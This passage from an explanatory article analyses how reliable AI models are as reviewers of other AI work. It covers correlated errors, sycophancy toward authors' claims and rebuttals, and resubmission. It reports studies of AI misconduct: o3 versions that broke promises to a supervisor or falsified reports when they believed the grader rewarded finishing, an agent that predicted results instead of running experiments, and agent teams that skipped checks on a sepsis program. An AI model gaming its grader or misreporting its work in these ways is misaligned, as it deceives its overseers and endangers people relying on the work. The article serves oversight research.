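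If the author and reviewer each miss 20% of faults, they both miss the same 4% of faults when their errors are independent, and the same 13.6% when the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The table applies these rates to the 500 faults.

| Correlation | Both miss | Faults left out of 500 | Reviewer's miss rate on the 100 faults it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 44 | 44% |
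| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68 | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 100% |

The last column gives the false approval rate that matters for release. With a correlation of 0.6, a reviewer that misses 20% of all faults misses 68% of those that reach it. If it approves 90% of sound work, its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, compared with 4.5 if the errors were uncorrelated. If 10% of the work it reviews is faulty, 7.7% of the work it approves will be faulty, instead of 2.4%.

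Two unrelated reviewers can have correlated misses because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a fifth of all faults are hard, and each reviewer misses 80% of the hard faults and 5% of the easy ones. Each then misses 20% overall, but 13% of faults get past both, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.56. Choosing a reviewer from another company would not reduce this part of the correlation.

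*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides real counts for the formula. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. In a fresh session, the same model found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Neither model found the remaining 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.31. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed.

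One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 still found more errors together than two reviews by Claude, 85 against 64. This may be because GPT-5.4 is different from Claude or because it is a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where this mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

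The counts are rough. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It compared the comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in that run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Errors that a model plants on request may also differ from those it makes by accident.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

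Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method is most reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

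In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a first screening. Of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

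Most of the failing programs had the same geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many checked the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle contains them when they form an obtuse triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages. A reviewer that made the same mistake would approve such a program. Some other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

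Ron and colleagues also found that voting helped despite the correlation. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. A second opinion seems most useful against mistakes that few others would make.

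### Models that agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer incorrectly. On Helm, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the gaps are large.

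More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with about 2. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company was associated with nearly 7 points more agreement, and accuracy with just over 1. More accurate models may make similar mistakes because they get the ordinary questions right, so the questions they miss are mostly misleading or have a wrong answer key.

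These shared errors affect review directly. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading the others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A team that upgrades the author but keeps the old reviewer may therefore see more false rejections.

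Asking many models does not reliably avoid shared errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

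The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would still be useful to someone who didn't know which model was best. It gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which probably explains part of its shortfall. Correlated errors also made a large difference. If the models had the same average accuracy of about 75% but their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

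Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and they conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. This figure is weak evidence for that, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

On these questions, models of similar ability gave more similar answers than models from the same company did. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models didn't receive or on a court ruling from after their training. The shared errors on those questions came from missing information, and supplying it would probably help more than adding another model.

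### Claude and GPT-5.5 as each other's reviewers

Multiple-choice questions show that models share errors, but not what happens when one model reviews another's work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model wrote a program for every task, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the task and the draft but could not run any code. Hidden tests determined whether the final program worked.

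| Author | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | | |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

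If shared mistakes were the main obstacle, each model should have repaired more of the other's failing drafts than the drafts' own author did. Claude did much better alone than GPT-5.5, so if the reviewer's strength were all that mattered, Claude should have repaired more drafts by both authors. Claude repaired more of GPT-5.5's drafts, as both explanations predict. The two reviewers tied on Claude's drafts, which neither explanation predicts.

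GPT-5.5 and Claude repaired the same number of Claude's failing drafts, and GPT-5.5 also broke 13 working ones. This result doesn't support the idea that a different model is a better reviewer simply because it is different. But 10 failing drafts are too few to settle the question, since a reviewer that repairs 3 of 10 could have a true repair rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

GPT-5.5 also repaired 64% of its own failing drafts, but this figure may overstate how often it noticed its own mistakes. The reviewer always had to return a complete program, so some repairs may have been successful second attempts at the task. Xiang and colleagues did not test how many tasks GPT-5.5 would have solved by starting again without seeing its draft. In one case counted as a repair, Claude removed the formatting marks around the code so that the testing program could read it.

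The experiment therefore doesn't measure false approval rates. When a failing draft stayed broken, the reviewer may have missed the fault, or seen it and failed to fix it. A reviewer that only gave verdicts might also have done less harm. If GPT-5.5 had wrongly rejected the 13 working drafts, the drafts would still have existed and someone could have checked the objections.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and had the impression that good reviews fixed a small flaw while bad ones replaced a working design. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs changing. If a reviewer edits the work at a release gate, the edited version needs its own check.

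### The case for review by the same model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code on a large scale. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed the code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the coding agent, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the agent's work.

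These percentages show that many of the comments were useful, but they don't measure what the reviewer missed. To measure that, OpenAI tested the reviewer on known bugs. It consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in the agent's code. Giving the reviewer less time to think also reduced its performance more on the agent's code than on human-written code.

The real gap may be larger than the one this test measured, because the known bugs came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed. The test therefore leaves out any bug that both the earlier and the current model overlook.

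*Broken by Default* (2026) reports how often models miss vulnerabilities in their own code. Researchers took 89 model-written programs that a logic solver had proved vulnerable to attack, and gave each one back to the model that wrote it for a security review. The models missed 19 of the 89, or 21%, with a margin of error from about 14% to 31%. Because all 89 programs were vulnerable, a model that called everything vulnerable would have had a perfect score.

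This result suggests that a model can make a mistake while writing and still recognise it when someone asks it to check the work. Review by the same model may catch such lapses reasonably well. It is much less likely to help when the model has learned something false, as Claude had about aircraft fuel reserves in Zietsman's experiment.

A second model can help catch a false belief only if it doesn't hold the same belief. Google's Gemini caught the swapped fuel reserves in all five runs, but OpenAI's model, like Claude, missed them in all five. All four models missed the medical coding fault, so a reviewer from another company would not have caught it.

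A reviewer can also be too generous to work even when it can recognise the faults. It may prefer its own style of writing, and most AI judges in the German law study marked model-written answers more generously than human-written ones. Raising the pass mark can offset this generosity, but it can't make up for a reviewer's false belief about what is correct.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

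Several agents can miss a fault that any one of them would have caught alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, where people in a group are less likely to act because each leaves it to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model.

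With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A model that behaves safely alone may therefore do much worse in a team, and its capability doesn't reliably predict how much worse.

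The teams were less likely than the single agent to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap, because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that could be due to chance.

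Requiring approvals did not reliably solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. In each arrangement, a part of the program counted as finished only after the reviewer approved it. The teams still did worse than the single agent, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

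In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent was responsible for meeting them and could change any file. Across the five models, programs built this way caught 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than those built by ordinary teams. All five models were from Anthropic, so the remedy may work differently with other companies' models. It still seems sensible to make one reviewer responsible for running the assembled work before release, however many others have approved the parts.

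### Measuring shared misses

A team can find out whether its reviewer shares the author's mistakes by comparing how well three checks catch the author's real faults: a review by the author's own model, a review by another company's model, and a check that uses no model. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a comparison close to this one.

In one of Dong's studies, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote code for steps of scientific problems. Tests written by scientists found 81 of the programs faulty and 150 correct. Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then each reviewed every program eight times. In the table, a program counts as rejected if any of the reviews raised a serious objection.

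| Reviewer of Haiku's code | Faulty programs approved | Correct programs rejected | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, eight readings | 74% | 18% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 38% | 20% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 27% | 36% | 2.4 |

Haiku's approval of its own code was almost worthless. GPT-5.6 Terra, reading each program once, rejected about the same share of correct programs but approved only about half as many faulty ones. As in the other studies, it could have done better because it is a stronger reviewer, because it makes different mistakes, or both. Some programs labelled faulty may actually be correct, since other researchers have found errors in the benchmark's tests.

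The threshold for rejection can make two models look more different than they are. On ordinary programming tasks, Dong had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company, review Haiku's code. Over eight readings, Sonnet rejected about 4% of the faulty programs, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6 Terra. When Dong counted every objection instead of only the serious ones, Sonnet's rate rose to 59% and GPT-5.6 Terra's to 35%, because Sonnet had objected to many of the faulty programs but rated its objections as minor. Sonnet also objected to more of the correct programs, 34% compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

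A check that doesn't use a model can miss different faults than an AI reviewer does. Dong put faults into 140 small tables of scientific data and tested them with GPT-5.6 Terra and with an ordinary program that applied rules from the data's documentation. The program missed 48 of the faulty tables and the AI reviewer missed 75. They missed 28 of the same tables, compared with about 26 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was therefore about 0.07, compared with 0.31 between the two models in Song's experiment. Dong chose the types of fault, so the correlation could be higher for faults that occur naturally.

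The AI reviewer and the program missed different types of fault. The reviewer missed every table with duplicated rows, which a program can find by comparing the rows, but it caught some cases of mixed units and swapped columns that the program missed. In another study, Dong checked whether the numbers in scientific reports were right. Software that traced each number to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their sources, but none of the 25 in which someone had written the same wrong number everywhere. The AI reviewer caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code.

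A team can run its own comparison as follows:

1. Collect faults that this author really made, using production incidents, hidden tests or expert checks of a random sample. Leave out faults that the team knows about only because one of the reviewers in the comparison caught them. Add sound work by the same author.
2. Run all three checks on every item. Give both models the same material and instructions, and start the author's model in a fresh session. The check without a model could be a set of tests based on the requirement.
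3. Record which faults each check misses, so that the team can also count the faults that each pair misses.
4. Run both models on another author's faults of similar difficulty. If the author's model does worse than the other model on both sets, it is probably just a weaker reviewer. If it falls behind only on its own faults, shared mistakes are the likelier explanation.

Here is an invented result for 200 faults. The last column shows how many faults each pair would miss if its misses were independent.

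| Checks that must approve | Faults missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Author's model | 80 | |
| Other company's model | 60 | |
| Tests from the requirement | 90 | |
| Author's model and other model | 48 | 24 |
| Author's model and tests | 38 | 36 |
| Other model and tests | 29 | 27 |

The tests miss the most faults on their own, but they are the best addition to either model because they miss different faults than the models do. A team that already uses the author's model for review would cut its misses from 80 to 48 by adding the other model, or to 38 by adding the tests. If the team can also replace the author's model with the other model, using that model and the tests would cut its misses to 29.

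Each additional check also rejects more sound work. If the other model and the tests each independently reject 10% of sound items, together they reject 19%. An approval from both then has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 / 0.145, or about 5.6, compared with 3 for the other model alone.

If the same model writes and reviews the work, upgrading it changes both the faults in the work and the reviewer's ability to find them, so the team should repeat the comparison after each upgrade.

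## When the reviewer gives way to the author

A reviewer may be able to recognise a fault and still approve the work because of how the author describes the work, how firmly the author argues for it, how it is written or how many times the author submits it. None of these improves the work. Each has a different remedy, so a team needs to know which ones affect its reviewer.

### The author's description

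Most changes come with the author's description, which the reviewer reads along with the code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a claim about code affects a model's verdict on it. The study used 247 files with a known security vulnerability and 250 in which developers had fixed one. Six models each judged every file under five prompts that differed only in what they claimed about the code. One prompt made no claim, and the strongest favourable one stated firmly that the code was free of a particular type of vulnerability.

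In each cell of the table, the result with no claim comes first and the result with the strong favourable claim second.

| Model | Vulnerable files approved | Fixed files approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% / 96.4% | 3.2% / 98.0% | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.6% / 91.5% | 31.6% / 94.8% | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.2% / 46.2% | 4.8% / 50.8% | 1.5 / 1.1 |
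| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% / 20.6% | 7.2% / 33.6% | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% / 24.5% | 4.3% / 45.1% | 1.7 / 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3% / 11.2% | 12.0% / 28.8% | 2.8 / 2.6 |

The claim made Claude Sonnet 4.5 about nine times as likely to approve a vulnerable file. But the model also approved far more of the fixed files, so the likelihood ratio of its approvals hardly changed. The claim seems to have made most of the models more willing to approve any file without making them much worse at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones, but many more vulnerable files would still be approved.

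When given no claim about whether the code was secure, the models called nearly all of it vulnerable, so their detection rates overstate how well they found real vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues read the reasons behind the correct detections and found that 46% (Opus 4.5) to 71% (Haiku) pointed to an unrelated issue. A mild suggestion that the code was secure lowered detection by less than 2 percentage points for both Claude 4.5 models, but by 54 points for Haiku.

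Information about the author can also change a verdict. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 score 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding one sentence saying that the paper came from a world-leading lab raised the score by 0.25 points on average, while adding one that named a lesser-known institution lowered it by 0.72. Rewriting the paper's claims in cautious language lowered the score by 0.39 points, and rewriting them in bolder language lowered it slightly.

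These are changes in scores, so their effect on approvals depends on how many papers are near the threshold. The penalty for caution is still worrying for a release gate, because it falls on authors who admit uncertainty.

A reviewer needs the requirement a change is meant to meet, but not the author's opinion that the change is safe. A team can give the reviewer the requirement and the work first, and show it the author's description only after it has recorded a verdict, to check whether the description is accurate.

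### A paired test for descriptions

A team can find out how much descriptions sway its own reviewer by submitting the same items with different ones:

1. Take items that experts have already labelled, both faulty and sound.
2. Write three descriptions of each. The neutral one states what the change does, the favourable one adds that the author is sure it is safe, and the critical one adds that the author has doubts. None of them should contain new facts about the work.
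3. Run every version in a new session, in random order. To test the effect of the author's name, show it in one version and hide it in another.
4. Run the neutral version twice, to see how often verdicts change by themselves.
5. Count the items whose verdict flips, separately for each direction.

Here is an invented result for 200 faulty items:

| | Approved with favourable description | Rejected with favourable description |
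|---|---|---|
| Approved with neutral description | 28 | 4 |
| Rejected with neutral description | 18 | 150 |

The false approval rate rises from 16% (32 of 200) with the neutral description to 23% (46 of 200) with the favourable one. Whether this difference could be chance depends only on the 22 items whose verdict flipped. The other 178 received the same verdict both times, so they don't help distinguish chance from an effect of the description.

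If the description had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would be about 0.4%. The favourable description therefore almost certainly made a difference. This is McNemar's test. With fewer than six flips, the result would not be significant at the usual 5% level even if every flip went the same way, and the team would need more items.

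Comparing the two neutral runs shows how much the reviewer's verdicts vary by chance. If the runs disagree on 8 items, 4 in each direction, the reviewer is somewhat erratic, but that doesn't explain a split of 18 to 4.

The team should run the same test on sound items, because a favourable description can raise their approval rate too, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the reviewer approves 90% of sound items with the neutral description and 95% with the favourable one, the likelihood ratio falls from 5.6 to 4.1, so an approval given with the favourable description is weaker evidence that an item is sound.

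### Pushback after a rejection

An author may argue with a reviewer's rejection. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how eight models respond to disagreement about multiple-choice questions. They paired each model's answer with a different answer from another model, choosing pairs so that the first model was right about half the time. In one condition, a user presented the other answer as a challenge to the answer the model had just given. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the better one.

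GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when a user presented the opposing argument, but only 13.4% when the same argument appeared in a side-by-side comparison. Every model except GPT-4o-mini gave way more often to the user. The table shows averages over all eight models.

| How the model met the other answer | Wrong answers given up | Correct answers given up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 56% | 31% | 1.8 |
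| From a user, with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 1.5 |
| From a user who asked "Are you sure?" | 65% | 43% | 1.5 |
| From a user who said what the answer "should be" | 93% | 76% | 1.2 |

An assertion without reasons was the most persuasive kind of challenge but the least useful, because the models gave up correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

The reviewer in the earlier example approves 90% of sound changes and 20% of faulty ones, so if 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, it rejects 90 sound changes and 80 faulty ones. If every author replied that the verdict should be "approve", and the reviewer gave way as often as these models did, it would then approve 84 of those sound changes and 61 of those faulty ones. The share of faults among approved changes would rise from 2.4% to 8.3%, and the likelihood ratio of an approval would fall from 4.5 to 1.2.

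This experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and tested them on quiz questions, not code reviews, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict a rate. But Wang and colleagues found that newer models give way too. When they answered the models' criticisms of the 100 papers with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence, scores rose by 0.53 points on average and none fell. They report that scores rose for 81% of papers in one place and 89% in another. Random variation can't explain this result, because it would have lowered some scores, but a neutral request to reconsider might also have raised some. *ReviewerToo* (2025), another study of AI peer reviewers, found that the reviewers' performance dropped after rounds of rebuttal.

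A reviewer can be right to change a verdict. *From peer review nuances to best practices* reports that human reviewers changed their overall score in 29.7% of the reviews in its 2026 analysis after the authors replied. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), replies that clarify a point with evidence are more likely to raise a score than vague defences. AI reviewers reject a good deal of sound work, as Jin and Chen found, so authors need some way to appeal.

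An appeal should therefore depend on something a new reviewer can check, such as a corrected version, a test result or a part of the requirement that the first reviewer overlooked. Kim and Khashabi suggest presenting the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. This reduces the pressure, but the models still gave up 31% of their correct answers when judging the answers side by side. If the author offers only an argument, the rejection should stand until a person has looked at it.

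### A liking for its own work

Since at least 2024, researchers have reported that AI judges prefer their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of this preference arises simply because a judge that answered a question wrongly may not know enough to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it.

The researchers tested this on questions where the judge's own answer was worse than another model's. The judge chose between the two, then chose again after the researchers replaced its answer with an equally bad one from a third model. They counted as self-preference only how much more the judge favored its own bad answer than the third model's. Over 37,448 comparisons, this was 10.4% of the self-preference that the usual method would have measured.

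The remainder was large for some models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 62% and 19 points. Hiding the author's name can't help a reviewer that doesn't know the right answer. These models are older, so the exact numbers matter less than the method.

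A model's rating of work can depend more on where the work appears in a conversation than on who is named as its author. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated code and other actions either in a new conversation, where a user presented the work, or in the conversation in which they had just produced it. When GPT-5 rated its own patches for real software projects in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for patches that didn't work.

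In one test with insecure code, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch. Allowing a model to reason for longer had no consistent effect. Telling it in a new conversation that it had written the patch also had no consistent effect, and typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of 10.

If a programmer asks a coding agent whether the work it has just finished is ready to merge, the answer is weaker evidence than the same model's verdict in a fresh session. Starting a new session for the review takes little effort and fixes this. Testing the reviewer on stored examples by other authors can miss the problem entirely. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it separated working patches from failing ones 99% of the time, even when the conversation made them look like its own.

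A reviewer may also favour a style that many models share. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had an AI reviewer judge 100 research papers written by people and 100 written by an AI agent on the same topics. The reviewer accepted 78% of the agent's papers and 49% of the human ones, although the agent had predicted the experimental results in all of its papers instead of running the experiments. In the 15 pairs of papers where the reviewer had most favoured the agent's, human judges preferred the human-written paper in 57% of comparisons and the agent's in 33%.

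When a model reworded 40% of the text in the human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance threshold of 6. The preference for model-written papers persisted with reviewers from other companies, so switching models may not remove it. A team can measure the effect with another paired test, in which a model rewords each item and the reviewer judges both versions.

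### Submitting until it passes

An author who can resubmit the same work needs only one approval. If a faulty item has an independent 20% chance of approval on each attempt, its chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Almost all sound work also passes by then, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.5. But if the reviewer misses the same faults every time, its false approval rate stays at 20% no matter how often authors resubmit.

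Real reviewers fall between these extremes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at its least random setting, and its verdict changed at least once on 20% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 was steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where it classified 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same answer every time on 91% of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one model changed its verdict on only 2.9% of cases over five passes, all of them close to its threshold, while another changed 11 of 82 verdicts between two runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes changed on an identical rerun, though the two models being compared were evenly matched, which makes changes more likely.

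The table adds an invented case between the extremes. In this case, 15% of faulty items always pass, 75% never do, and 10% have an even chance of passing each time. Among sound items, 85% always pass, 5% never do, and 10% have an even chance each time. The figures in the last column hold if 10% of all items are faulty.

| Reviewer's verdicts on unchanged work | Faulty items approved within five attempts | Sound items approved within five attempts | Likelihood ratio | Faulty among the approved |
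|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance each time | 67% | Almost 100% | 1.5 | 6.9% |
| Some items vary | 25% | 95% | 3.8 | 2.8% |
| Always the same | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 2.4% |

These figures cover everything that passes within five attempts, so they understate the risk in work that the reviewer has already rejected. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer first rejects 90 sound ones and 80 faulty ones. If the authors resubmit all 170 unchanged and each gets a fresh chance, the reviewer approves 81 sound ones and 16 faulty ones. Of these second-attempt approvals, 16.5% are faulty, compared with 10% of changes before any review. In the invented middle case, the figure is exactly 10%, because the approval only cancels out the earlier rejection.

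The release gate should log every verdict, including rejections, and give the most weight to the first. Work gets a second verdict only if the first was a rejection, so looking only at the latest verdict hides the evidence against the work. If the reviewer rejects work and later approves it unchanged, the work should go to a person or a different kind of check.

Revised work needs a new review, but it is more likely to be faulty than new work. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, cite an experiment, SWE-Review, in which coding agents revised 100 correctly rejected patches. The agents resolved 8% of them after a rejection without an explanation and 21% after a rejection with one. At the higher rate, the authors in the example would repair 17 of their 80 faulty changes and send back 63 that were still faulty. Even if they damaged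 none of the 90 sound ones, 37% of the resubmitted work would be faulty. If the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, about 12% of the resubmitted work it approved would be faulty.

Li and colleagues' reviewer had accepted all of the agent's papers by the third round. Human annotators found that the first revision had improved 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix. The higher scores were therefore partly deserved, but rewriting could not supply the missing experiments.

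Revision can even make work worse if the reviewer doesn't know the requirements. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the constraints the answers had to meet. On instruction-following tasks, the answers got worse with each round of revision.

These figures all concern honest authors. A false approval rate measured on honest mistakes does not apply to people who deliberately try to get faulty work approved. The attacks that Gong and colleagues studied confirm this.

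### Work trained to please a grader

Training can favour faulty work that gets past a reviewer, as resubmission can for a single change, but on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a set of tests or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Faulty work also scores well when the grader misses the faults, so training reinforces it along with good work.

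A model can also learn to work out what its grader wants and aim for that. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that cares about the developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences.

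Each copy then got a programming task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

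The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicting preferences about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so the later versions weren't just more responsive to anything they had read. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. The versions were unfinished, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

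The study didn't test release reviewers, but it has a fairly direct implication for them. If the reviewer resembles the training grader, the author has had a lot of practice at passing this kind of review. Training will have removed many of the faults the reviewer catches but few of those it misses. Here is an invented example with 1,000 changes and a reviewer that approves 90% of sound work.

| Author model | Faults the reviewer catches | Faults it misses | False approval rate | Likelihood ratio | Faulty among the approved |
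|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 20% | 4.5 | 2.4% |
| Trained, makes fewer of the faults the reviewer catches | 20 | 20 | 50% | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| Also makes more of the faults the reviewer misses | 20 | 40 | 67% | 1.35 | 4.5% |

In the second row, training has cut the number of faulty changes from 100 to 40, but approved work is hardly any safer than before. In the third row, the author still makes fewer faulty changes than before training, and the reviewer approves 886 changes instead of 830. The higher approval rate would look like an improvement, but the share of approved changes that are faulty has nearly doubled.

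An organisation that trains its own models should therefore keep the release reviewer, its prompt and its grading criteria out of training. An organisation that buys a model usually can't find out which grader the developer used in training, and a reviewer from the same developer may well resemble that grader. The buyer can still measure how well the reviewer catches real faults in the model's work, and can add checks that the model has never trained against, such as new tests written from the buyer's own requirements.

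The same thing can happen on a small scale without any training. If a team keeps adjusting the author's prompt until the reviewer approves more of its work, it is selecting for whatever the reviewer tends to approve. Experts should check a fresh sample of the approved work before anyone concludes that the new prompt is better.

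## How people act on an AI approval

Many organisations ask a person to sign off work after an AI reviewer has approved it. Signing off lowers the risk only if that person catches faults the AI missed. In the earlier example, the AI reviewer approves 830 of 1,000 changes, and 20 of the 830 are faulty. The share of faulty work stays at 2.4% if the person signs off all 830, and roughly halves if they stop 10 of the faulty changes and few of the sound ones.

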